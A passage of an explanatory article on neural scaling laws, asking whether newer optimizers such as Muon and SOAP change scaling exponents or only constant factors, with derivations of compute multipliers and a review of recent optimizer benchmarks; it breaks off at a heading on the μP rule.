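# Do Better Optimizers and Training Recipes Change Scaling Exponents or Only Constant Factors?

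## Slope, intercept and the compute multiplier

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes, measuring their performance, and fitting a curve to the results. For language models the curve is close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error that more compute can still remove. Developers use these laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat, and forecasters use them to estimate how fast models will improve.

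As hardware improves, developers also find better optimizers, which are the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, and better training recipes, meaning the architecture, the treatment of the data and settings such as the learning rate. A better method reaches the same performance with less computation. It may lower the whole scaling curve by a fixed proportion, saving, say, 30% of the computation at every scale. Or it may make the curve steeper, so that the percentage saved grows with the size of the training run. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, ask which of these Muon, a recent optimizer, does. The answer determines whether a forecaster can treat better algorithms as a fixed multiple of physical computing power.

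### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, for the correct token.

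Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run (floating-point operations, or FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual estimate. Running a model forward costs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, costs about twice as much again. With N parameters and D training tokens, that makes

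C ≈ 6·N·D.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares the 6ND shortcut with a full count of operations for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the ratio of the two stays between 0.99 and 1.10. For the paper's own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), the shortcut gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The shortcut doesn't account for the optimizer, so a comparison based on it leaves out any extra arithmetic that a more elaborate optimizer performs at each step.

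The scaling law in compute is then

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ).

E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, and A·C^(−γ) is the reducible loss. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − γ·log C, which is a straight line in log C. The scaling exponent γ sets its slope and the constant factor A sets its height. Ten times the compute removes 11% of the reducible loss when γ = 0.05 and 34% when γ = 0.178.

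### Where the compute exponent comes from

C on its own does not fix a training run, since a developer can spend the same budget on a large model and few tokens or on a small model and many. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore fitted a law in two variables to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

The A in the parameter term differs from the A in the one-variable law. They interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the loss added by stopping after a finite number of optimization steps on a finite sample of text, and it is the most natural place to look for an optimizer's effect.

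To find the best split of a budget, substitute D = C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The condition that comes out is

α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β),

so at the optimum the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio, β to α. Solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), and since N·D is proportional to C, D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Put either back into its penalty term and the result is the same power of compute:

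L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β).

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) uses the same formula for models in high-energy physics. The formula can also be written as 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, which shows that the compute exponent γ is always smaller than both α and β, and is half of each when they are equal.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives γ = 0.155 when calculated from the unrounded values. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted them. They obtained E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, with standard errors of 0.02 on both α and β, which gives γ = 0.178. They traced much of the discrepancy to the original fitting routine, which had stopped too early.

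A change in one term's exponent changes the compute exponent γ by a smaller amount. Near the refitted values, an optimizer that raised β by 0.01 and left α unchanged would raise γ by only about 0.0024.

### The compute multiplier

An advantage is usually expressed as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the baseline needs to reach the same loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) computes it by inverting the two fitted laws at a chosen loss and dividing the baseline's compute budget by the other method's. A multiplier of 1.25 means the baseline needs 25% more compute.

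Let the index 0 stand for the baseline and 1 for the new method, and suppose that both have the same floor E. They reach equal loss when

A0·C0^(−γ0) = A1·C1^(−γ1).

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier M = C0/C1 is

M = (A0/A1)^(1/γ).

The formula does not depend on compute, so the new method is ahead by the same factor at 10^20 FLOP and at 10^26. The same holds for an optimizer with a constant token multiplier, meaning that at every model size it reaches with D tokens the same loss the baseline reaches with ρ·D. If both split their budgets optimally, the optimizer's loss at budget C equals the baseline's loss at ρ·C, so its compute multiplier is ρ.

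If the exponents differ, solving for C1 in terms of C0 gives

M = (A0/A1)^(1/γ1) · C0^((γ1−γ0)/γ1).

If the exponents differ, the multiplier is a power law in the baseline's compute, with exponent (γ1−γ0)/γ1. Measured against the new method's compute, the exponent is (γ1−γ0)/γ0, which is almost the same when γ1 is close to γ0. When γ1 is above γ0, the multiplier keeps growing with compute as long as both power laws hold.

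If γ0 = 0.050 and γ1 = 0.052, the multiplier grows as C0^(0.0385). Over five orders of magnitude, such as from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP, it grows by a factor of 10^(0.192), or about 1.56, which would turn a 1.4-fold advantage into a 2.2-fold one. Over a single order of magnitude it grows by only 9%, so detecting the growth in an experiment over that range would require distinguishing a multiplier of 1.40 from one of 1.53.

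A method that starts ahead can fall behind if its exponent is lower than the baseline's. If its exponent is 0.048 and the baseline's is 0.050, a 1.4-fold compute advantage shrinks by about 9% with each tenfold increase in compute. The advantage is gone after three and a half orders of magnitude, and beyond that the baseline is better. Several benchmarks of newer optimizers have found that the multiplier falls as models grow. That decline is consistent with an eventual crossing, but the multiplier could also level off above one.

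How fast the advantage grows depends on the ratio of the exponents, not their difference. Starting from γ0 = 0.178, a rise of 0.002 multiplies the advantage by only 1.14 over five orders of magnitude of compute, and matching the factor of 1.56 takes a rise to about 0.185. The numerical value of A depends on the unit of compute. This unit cancels when two methods have equal exponents, but otherwise which method has the better constant depends on the chosen reference budget. Chen and colleagues therefore write C/C0 in place of C, where C0 is a chosen base compute.

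### Small exponents and small differences in loss

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out how sensitive these multipliers are to small differences in loss. For a pure power law L ∝ C^(−γ), a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute that is 1/γ times as large. At γ = 0.05 the factor is 20, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference in compute of about 40% by this approximation, or nearly 50% exactly (1.02^20 = 1.49). Conversely, a 1.4-fold speed-up corresponds to a loss difference of only 1.7%. A somewhat mistuned learning rate for one of the two optimizers can raise its loss by that much, in which case the experiment measures the tuning rather than the optimizers.

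The margin is even smaller when the loss is near its floor. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 is the floor and less than 0.16 is reducible. A 1.4-fold compute multiplier at γ = 0.178 changes the reducible part by 6%, which is 0.009 nats, or less than half a percent of the total loss.

### Which exponent a paper reports

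"Scaling exponent" refers to different quantities in different papers. Kaplan and colleagues alone reported four exponents, for parameters (with ample data), tokens (with a large model and early stopping), optimization steps and compute.

| Fit | Floor E | Parameters | Tokens | Steps | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.76 | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | – | 0.155 |
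| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | – | 0.178 |

The step exponent is much larger than the others because it measures how quickly a model of fixed size approaches the best loss that its size allows. An optimizer that raises it makes each model converge sooner, but the effect on the compute exponent depends on the other terms. In Kaplan and colleagues' analysis, the reciprocal of the compute exponent is the sum of the reciprocals of the exponents for steps, parameters and batch size (0.21), so the parameter exponent, which is the smallest, contributes most to the sum. Their rounded values give a compute exponent of 0.052, while the direct fit gave 0.050. These two estimates are considered to agree, although they differ by as much as the exponents in the worked example above.

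The gap between 0.05 and 0.178 also comes mostly from how the exponents were estimated, not from better training. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) used the Chinchilla law to generate artificial training curves for 20 model sizes from 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, the range that Kaplan and colleagues had used. Like the earlier study, Pearce and Song left the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) out of the count and fitted a power law without a floor. They got a compute exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported before adjusting for batch size.

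If L = E + A·C^(−γ), where E is the loss floor, the slope of the total loss on log-log axes has magnitude γ·(L − E)/L, the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. When a third of the loss is reducible, an exponent of 0.178 appears as a slope of about 0.06. The slope flattens as the model improves, so the exponent from a fit without a floor also depends on which scales are included. Two papers that report exponents of 0.05 and 0.18 may therefore be describing the same curve. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters and including the floor in the fit.

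The choice of variable matters just as much for optimizers. Ramani and Jain report an exponent in model size N, measured in a simplified mathematical model of learning. A multiplier computed from this exponent shows how many more parameters the baseline would need, and they warn against reading it as a saving in operations.

### What a change in the floor would mean

The derivation of the multiplier assumed that both methods have the same loss floor, E. If the floor is the entropy of the text, two methods with the same data, tokenizer and test set must share it, since no optimizer can predict what is random. Pearce and Song allow that biases or limits of the learning algorithm may also contribute to the floor, in which case a better method could lower it.

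Changing the loss floor would have more drastic consequences than steepening the slope. If the new method's floor E1 is below the baseline's floor E0, the new method can reach losses between E1 and E0 with finite compute, which the baseline can never do. The compute multiplier goes to infinity as the loss approaches E0, whatever the two exponents are. A method with a higher floor does worse than the baseline once compute is large enough, even if its exponent is better.

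A difference in fitted floors is usually weaker evidence than that. The floor, E, is extrapolated far beyond the largest run, and a higher floor with a steeper slope can give almost the same curve over the range of the data. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate law to each of five optimizers on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the floors ranged from 1.80 to 2.11. Taken literally, the fits give AdamW, the standard optimizer, both the steepest curve (the highest α and β) and the worst limit (the highest floor). Volkova and colleagues conclude that such separate fits are unstable. An exponent reported without its floor is therefore hard to interpret.

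### What AdamW, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon do to a gradient

Each training step calculates the gradient on a batch of text. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. The weights of a layer form a matrix, so their gradient is a matrix G of the same shape. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies G by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. The newer optimizers differ in how they transform G before subtracting it.

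AdamW has been the default for about a decade. For each entry of G, it keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This scaling depends only on the entry's own history, and it gives smaller steps than SGD to entries with persistently large gradients and larger steps to entries with small ones. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly at every step (weight decay).

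Shampoo treats the gradient matrix G as a whole. It keeps running averages of G·Gᵀ and Gᵀ·G, which measure how the rows of G vary with one another and how the columns do. It then multiplies G on the left by an inverse power of the first average and on the right by an inverse power of the second. The original version used the power −1/4 on each side, but later work found that −1/2 performs better. The time needed to compute these powers grows with the cube of the layer's width, so implementations often split large matrices into blocks.

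SOAP uses only the eigenvectors of Shampoo's two matrices. It rotates the gradient into the coordinate system they define, applies Adam's entry-by-entry rescaling there, and rotates the result back before updating the weights. The coordinate system changes slowly during training.

Muon, which Keller Jordan described in 2024, averages recent gradients and replaces the average with the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix. If the averaged gradient has the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, Muon discards the singular values Σ and keeps UVᵀ, so every direction present in G gets a step of equal size. Newton–Schulz iteration approximates UVᵀ without computing the decomposition. Shampoo without its running averages gives the same update, because its two factors, each raised to the power −1/4, together cancel Σ exactly. In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues use Muon for the hidden layers and Adam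 for the embedding and output layers.

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon are matrix-preconditioned optimizers. Each does somewhat more arithmetic per step than AdamW and is designed to need fewer steps.

### The older view: exponents belong to the data

For years, researchers expected better optimizers and training recipes to change the intercept rather than the slope. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on growing portions of each dataset, choosing the best-performing model size for each portion. Within a domain, different architectures gave nearly the same exponent. For word-level language modeling, two kinds of recurrent network both had exponents within 1% of 0.0656. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures and optimizers shift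 the curve down without changing its slope, and that the exponent probably depends on the problem or the distribution of the data.

Their evidence on optimizers came from one comparison. Character-level language models had a data exponent of 0.0936 with SGD and 0.0954 with Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, and Adam's loss was about 5% lower throughout. At such an exponent, a 5% lower loss is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much data. The difference in exponents would have raised that multiplier by only about 12% over the experiment's 400-fold range of dataset sizes.

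But these are exponents in data, and the best model size depended on the optimizer. It grew as the 0.78th power of the data with SGD and as the 0.92nd power with Adam, and Adam's best models had 8 to 11 times as many parameters as SGD's. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, with equal numbers of passes over the dataset, the exponents become roughly 0.053 for SGD and 0.050 for Adam, and their order reverses. This conversion is crude, but nearly equal data exponents still do not establish equal compute exponents.

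Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, reached a similar conclusion for machine translation, using datasets of 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared an encoder-decoder transformer, a decoder-only transformer and a hybrid of transformer and recurrent network, each with about 300 million parameters. A single data exponent of 0.285 fitted all three. They concluded that one can make up for a somewhat worse architecture by multiplying the training data by a constant factor, (α1/α2)^(1/p), where α1 and α2 are the coefficients of the two architectures and p is the shared exponent. Their coefficients imply that the encoder-decoder model needs about a third more data to match the decoder-only model when data, not model size, is the bottleneck. Filtering the data or adding random noise to it also did not change the exponent.

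The one exception came when Bansal and colleagues replaced the human-written source sentences with machine translations of the target sentences. The exponent fell from about 0.28 to about 0.19, and a larger translation model did not restore it. This fits the idea that the exponent is a property of the data. They mention a conjecture that the exponent reflects the dimension of the data manifold as the model represents it, which is roughly the number of independent ways the examples vary. If so, most architecture changes would not alter the exponent.

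In 2026, Chen and colleagues still called this the conventional wisdom, though they argued against it. There was never much evidence that it held for optimizers. Bansal and colleagues found that a common exponent fitted their curves well, which is a weaker test than fitting each curve separately and comparing the exponents, and they trained every model with the same optimizer, Adafactor. Hoffmann and colleagues, writing in the same year as Bansal, said that future models and training approaches should try to raise both exponents, α and β, so they did not treat them as fixed. The only other evidence was the comparison of SGD with Adam on recurrent networks, which was made several years before SOAP or Muon existed.

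## Optimizer benchmarks in which the speed-up shrinks with model size

By September 2025, the papers introducing ten new optimizers had claimed speed-ups over AdamW of 1.4 to 3 times, with most claiming 2. AdamW remained the standard choice at large developers, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as the notable exception. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested these claims by tuning every optimizer with the same care. None of the newer optimizers was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speed-up from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models.

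### How Wen and colleagues tuned the optimizers

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers by their loss on held-out web text at the end of training. Muon, SOAP, Scion and Kron are matrix-preconditioned. Nesterov AdamW (NAdamW), Mars and Cautious modify AdamW to make its steps less noisy, Lion and Adam-mini need less memory, and Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss. The models were Llama-style transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. All have 32 layers, so the larger ones are only wider. Wen and colleagues took 20 tokens per parameter as compute-optimal and trained on 1, 2, 4 or 8 times that number, a multiple called the overtraining factor.

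The tuning had three phases. In the first, they started each optimizer from settings close to those in its original paper and varied one hyperparameter at a time: learning rate, weight decay, batch size, warmup length and several others. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated the process until no change did. They did this for the three smaller models at an overtraining factor of 1, and for the 130M model also at factors of 2, 4 and 8.

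For many hyperparameters, one value was close to the best in every case. The second phase tuned only the others, in longer runs of the 300M and 520M models. AdamW still had four hyperparameters to tune (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only its learning rate.

This kind of search takes too much compute at 1.2B parameters, so in the third phase they predicted the best hyperparameters instead. They fitted each remaining hyperparameter with a power law in model size and number of tokens, using the twelve settings already tuned. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2B and an overtraining factor of 1. The predicted hyperparameters gave a loss within 0.003 nats of the best. An earlier write-up of the project, *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, gave the margin as 0.006.

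### From a difference in loss to a speed-up

The speed-ups in the benchmark are token multipliers. For each model size N, Wen and colleagues fitted AdamW's final losses with a curve in the number of training tokens D,

L_N(D) = a·D^(−b) + e,

where a, b and e differ from one size to the next. If another optimizer reaches a loss L after D tokens, they solve this equation for the number of tokens with which AdamW would reach L, and divide by D. At 1.2B parameters and an overtraining factor of 1, for example, Muon ended at 2.886 nats and AdamW at 2.905. With twice as many tokens AdamW reached 2.836. It would therefore need about a quarter of a doubling to catch up, which is a multiplier of about 1.2.

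The table gives the published AdamW and Muon losses for the shortest and longest runs that cover all four sizes. The multipliers are approximate and come from the same interpolation method.

| Parameters | AdamW, factor 1 | Muon, factor 1 | Multiplier | AdamW, factor 8 | Muon, factor 8 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 3.529 | 3.464 | 1.4 | 3.262 | 3.240 | 1.3 |
| 300M | 3.264 | 3.224 | 1.3 | 3.043 | 3.032 | 1.2 |
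| 520M | 3.110 | 3.073 | 1.3 | 2.913 | 2.900 | 1.3 |
| 1.2B | 2.905 | 2.886 | 1.2 | 2.752 | 2.748 | 1.1 |

The paper's abstract reports that the speed-up falls from 1.4× to 1.1×, which matches the highest and lowest entries. At a fixed overtraining factor, the speed-up falls slightly less, from 1.4× to 1.2× or from 1.3× to 1.1×. It doesn't fall between the 300M and 520M models.

At 1.2B the matrix-preconditioned optimizers also lose their lead over simpler methods. In the longest runs, SOAP and NAdamW ended at a loss of 2.749 nats, within 0.001 of Muon, although NAdamW is a small modification of AdamW. Average accuracy on ten standard benchmarks was 67.2% for AdamW, 67.0% for Muon and 66.7% for NAdamW. Wen and colleagues put the extra arithmetic per step at under 10% in a good implementation. The token multiplier doesn't include this overhead, which could cancel most of the gain at a multiplier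 of 1.1.

The speed-up also depends on the number of training tokens. Wen and colleagues report that the speed-ups of Muon, SOAP and Kron grow with longer training, and that SOAP and Kron overtake Muon at an overtraining factor of about 8. They suggest that SOAP and Kron benefit because their running averages become more useful in long runs. The evidence that the order changes is weak, though. At an overtraining factor of 16, SOAP beat Muon by only 0.001 nats at both 130M and 300M, less than the improvement the researchers required before changing a hyperparameter.

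### How much of the earlier claims came from weak baselines

Many of the earlier papers compared their optimizer with an AdamW whose learning rate was too low. The papers on Sophia, Mars, Cautious, FOCUS and a block-wise version of Adam all claimed 2× speed-ups over baselines similar to the GPT-3 training recipe, with a peak learning rate of about 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate makes AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of 100M parameters. The best learning rate they found for AdamW at 130M was 0.008, about thirteen times as high as in those baselines. A new optimizer could therefore have shown a 2× speed-up without being better than a well-tuned AdamW.

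Most of the advantage disappears when both optimizers are tuned. At 520M parameters, Mars's loss was only 0.003 to 0.009 nats below AdamW's, a gain equivalent to training on roughly 5 to 15% more tokens. In the first version of the Mars paper, AdamW had already done much better with a higher learning rate. SOAP, whose developers had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, kept most of its claimed 1.4× speed-up, with 1.2× to 1.3× in the retest at 300M and 520M. Other claims came from unusual conditions. The tests of SWAN and DION used fewer tokens than is compute-optimal, and matrix preconditioning may help more in that setting. The tests of SPlus kept the learning rate constant.

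A small tuning error can raise an optimizer's loss by as much as one optimizer's lead over another. At 130M and an overtraining factor of 1, halving AdamW's learning rate raised its loss by 0.021 nats. Doubling its batch size raised it by 0.082, which is more than Muon's lead of 0.065. In the longest runs at 520M, doubling SOAP's learning rate raised its loss from 2.899 to 2.906, the same as Mars's final loss. Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because their best settings differ. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

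### Why rankings flip while the learning rate decays

How optimizers rank can also depend on when in training their losses are compared. Training usually begins with a high learning rate, which then falls to zero or close to it. While the rate is high, random differences between batches keep pushing the weights away from the best nearby values, which raises the loss. Much of this excess loss disappears as the learning rate falls. An optimizer that makes more lasting progress but takes noisier steps can therefore have a higher loss for most of the run and still finish with a lower one.

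According to Wen and colleagues' *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, weight decay raises the loss before the learning rate decays but lowers the final loss, so someone who compared two optimizers halfway through training might conclude that weight decay does harm. They also saw some pairs of loss curves cross several times as the learning rate decayed, and they recommend comparing only finished runs.

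### Semenov and colleagues: a second benchmark with a different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. The dense models have 124M to 720M parameters. The paper ranks optimizers by final loss and doesn't compute speed-ups, so it provides only indirect evidence on whether speed-ups shrink with model size.

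Some of the results support a speed-up that shrinks with model size. At 720M parameters, SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to the compute-optimal length, but by less than at 124M and 210M. In the longest run, at an overtraining factor of about 3.3, AdamW finished ahead. The batch size also grew, from 131,000 tokens to 1 million, so model size may not be the cause of SOAP's weaker results.

Other results from Semenov and colleagues conflict with those of Wen and colleagues. SOAP's lead shrinks with longer training, whereas Wen and colleagues saw it grow. Mars, which Wen and colleagues found barely better than AdamW, comes second at 720M, well ahead of most of the others. First place goes to an optimizer Wen and colleagues did not test, AdEMAMix, which is a version of AdamW with an additional, slower average of past gradients. One likely reason for the conflict over SOAP is that Semenov and colleagues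 tuned each optimizer for a run of about compute-optimal length and then reused the settings in longer runs. When they tuned again for a long run at 124M, SOAP and Muon came closer to AdEMAMix.

A missing setting can also look like an effect of scale. In the same tests, the original Muon, which applied no weight decay to the hidden layers, got worse relative to the other optimizers as the models grew. A version with weight decay on all weights stayed competitive at every size.

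### Liu and colleagues: half of AdamW's compute

Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI had already addressed the missing weight decay in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). They noticed that Muon's advantage shrank in larger models and longer runs, and that some weights were growing too large, so they added weight decay. They also rescaled Muon's update for each matrix according to its shape, so that the typical size of an update matched AdamW's. With these two changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a compute multiplier of about 1.9, for models of 399M to 1.5B parameters. That is close to the size range in which Wen and colleagues saw the advantage drop to 1.1× or 1.2×.

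The three studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 4 sizes, 130M to 1.2B | 4 sizes, 124M to 720M | 5 sizes, 399M to 1.5B |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160, some runs 320 | about 5 to 270 | 22 to 26 |
| Context length in tokens | 4,096 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Batch size in tokens | mostly 0.5 to 1 million | 16,000 to 2 million | 0.8 to 2.1 million |
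| Tuning of AdamW | full search on small models, extrapolated to 1.2B | near compute-optimal length, reused for longer runs | search over learning rate and batch size |
| Tuning of the rivals | same procedure | same procedure | settings copied from AdamW |
| Measure | token multiplier | rank by final loss | compute multiplier |
| Result | best methods fall from 1.4× to 1.1× | SOAP's lead shrinks, Muon with weight decay is steady | Muon about 1.9× |

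Wen and colleagues again attribute much of the difference to the learning rate. Liu and colleagues trained their 1.1B model with AdamW at a rate of 0.00086, whereas 0.002 was best in the 1.2B runs of Wen and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues had searched for the best learning rate and batch size at several compute budgets, and their data, batches and context length were all different, so the best rate for their setup may have been lower. Outsiders can't repeat the search because the dataset is private. Muon ran with settings chosen for AdamW, which would tend to understate its advantage.

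The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For a true multiplier of 1.2 to be measured as 1.9, AdamW's loss would have to be about 2.5% too high, or 0.06 nats at a loss of 2.4. In the 130M runs of Wen and colleagues, using half the best learning rate raised the loss by only a third of that amount.

Liu and colleagues also compared Muon and AdamW on a larger model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.2 billion are active for any one token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon model scored 19.8% on a set of mathematics problems and the AdamW model 16.1%, while the two scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But they took both models from the middle of a longer training schedule, before the learning rate had fallen to its minimum. Wen and colleagues warn that comparing models at that point may favor Muon considerably.

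The two studies disagree mainly about how big Muon's advantage is, and much less about how it changes with scale. There is no sign in either that it grows. Liu and colleagues fitted power laws without a floor, 2.506·C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608·C^(−0.054) for AdamW. AdamW has the higher exponent, so the multiplier falls in their data too, roughly as C^(−0.037), or by 10% over their 16-fold range of compute. The exponents are rounded to three decimals, so the true difference between them could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003.

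### Where a straight line would put the end of the advantage

It's tempting to extend the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. From 130M to 1.2B parameters, model size grows by a factor of 9.2. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows as the square of that, by a factor of 85. Suppose that the multiplier M is a straight line on log-log axes, as it would be if the two optimizers had different exponents and the same floor. Its slope is then

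s = ln(1.4/1.1) / ln(85) = 0.054,

and M falls as C^(−0.054). It goes from 1.1 to 1 when compute has grown by another factor of 1.1^(1/0.054), which is about 5.8. That corresponds to 2.4 times as many parameters, so the advantage would vanish at about 3 billion. If AdamW's exponent were 0.178, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, Muon's would have to be about 0.168.

The arithmetic is correct, but the data can't support the conclusion. At 1.2B parameters and an overtraining factor of 8, the multiplier of 1.1 comes from a difference of 0.004 nats between one Muon run and one AdamW run. The method for predicting hyperparameters was off by up to 0.003 nats in the one case where Wen and colleagues checked it. An error of that size in either direction would put the multiplier between 1.02 and 1.19, and the crossing between 1.4 billion and 13 billion parameters. At an overtraining factor of 1, the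 multiplier falls from 1.4 to 1.2, which puts the crossing at about 17 billion. The scaling laws that Wen and colleagues fitted to all their AdamW and Muon runs predict that Muon will be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion.

The straight line is also an assumption, and results from four model sizes that include a flat stretch can't rule out a multiplier that levels off. A trend from two or three sizes can also show the speed-up growing with model size. *NorMuon* (2025) introduces a variant of Muon and reports that ordinary Muon needed 6% more steps than the variant at 124M parameters and 15% more at 350M. The same extrapolation would imply that NorMuon's advantage grows without limit.

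Results from larger models show no sign of a crossing at 3 billion parameters. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW across five model sizes from 100M to 4B parameters. This is a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.2 times, close to what Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2B. The advantage held steady or grew with larger batches, which matters because large developers use large batches to save time.

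*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the optimizers on two larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One has 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) and the other has 72 billion (8 billion active). Muon matched or beat AdamW on both at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, some 35 times the compute of the longest 1.2B run in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues. The comparison uses scores on downstream tasks and gives no speed-up multiplier, so it suggests that AdamW had not overtaken Muon by that scale but can't show whether Muon's advantage had shrunk. Developers seem to believe that some of the advantage remains. The PyTorch project, which maintains a widely used library for training neural networks, lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon or a variant of it.

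### What could make a speed-up shrink

A falling multiplier can come from a lower scaling exponent, which better tuning would not fix, but an optimizer may also lose part of its constant-factor advantage in larger models because of how it is implemented. To save memory, Wen and colleagues had SOAP split large matrices into blocks of at most 512 rows and columns. One block covers a whole square attention matrix in a model of width 512, but only a ninth of one in the 1.2B model, which has a width of 1,536. At 520M, reducing the block size from 512 to 128 raised SOAP's loss from 3.004 to 3.013. The 1.2B runs also stored SOAP's momentum at lower precision. A better implementation would recover any advantage lost in these ways. However, block size can't explain the decline of Muon, which works on whole matrices.

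Tuning may also get worse as models grow. In the compute-optimal runs at 1.2B, Wen and colleagues tried twenty configurations of AdamW, two of Muon and one of SOAP. The SOAP run reached a loss of 2.940 nats, much worse than AdamW's 2.905, although SOAP beat AdamW when both trained on twice as many tokens. Poor settings seem a more likely explanation than a real reversal. Muon's multiplier also has its largest drop after 300M between 520M and 1.2B, where the researchers switched from searching for settings directly to predicting them.

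Because the speed-up depends on the length of training, a study in which the ratio of tokens to parameters changes with model size would find a trend even if size itself had no effect. Wen and colleagues avoided this by comparing sizes at the same overtraining factor, but they used 20 tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal ratio for every optimizer. If the best ratio for Muon differs from AdamW's, or changes differently with scale, a comparison at a fixed ratio understates how well Muon could perform with the same compute.

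Poor tuning is the easiest of these explanations to test, because if it is the cause, the decline should disappear once the hyperparameters are scaled correctly with model size. When Qiu and colleagues scaled them this way, they measured a steady speed-up of about 1.4×.

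## How the scaling of learning rate and weight decay alters the measured speed-up

A researcher can search for the best learning rate on a model of 100 million parameters, but repeating the search on a model a hundred times larger would take far more compute than the final training run. Researchers therefore usually tune a small model and use a rule to convert its best settings into settings for the large one, a practice called hyperparameter transfer. If the rule suits one optimizer better than another, the resulting error grows with model size, and a constant speed-up can look like a shrinking one.

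Numbers from the 2025 benchmark by Wen and colleagues show how large this effect could be. Halving AdamW's learning rate raised the loss of their smallest model by 0.6%. Suppose that a new optimizer is equally sensitive, that its loss rises with the square of the distance from the best rate (measured in doublings), and that its best rate falls in proportion to the model's width, the length of the vectors passed between layers. Suppose also that its true compute multiplier over AdamW is 1.4 at every size. A researcher tunes both optimizers at width 512 and then trains at the benchmark's three larger widths, but forgets to rescale one of the two learning rates. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the measured multipliers are:

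| Width | Rise in loss from the wrong rate | New optimizer not rescaled | AdamW not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 768 | 0.2% | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| 1,536 | 1.5% | 1.04 | 1.88 |

In the third column, a constant advantage has almost disappeared at three times the width of the tuned model. In the last column, the same advantage grows with size because the baseline's hyperparameters are scaled badly, just as it would with a better scaling exponent.

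### The μP rule for Adam and Muon

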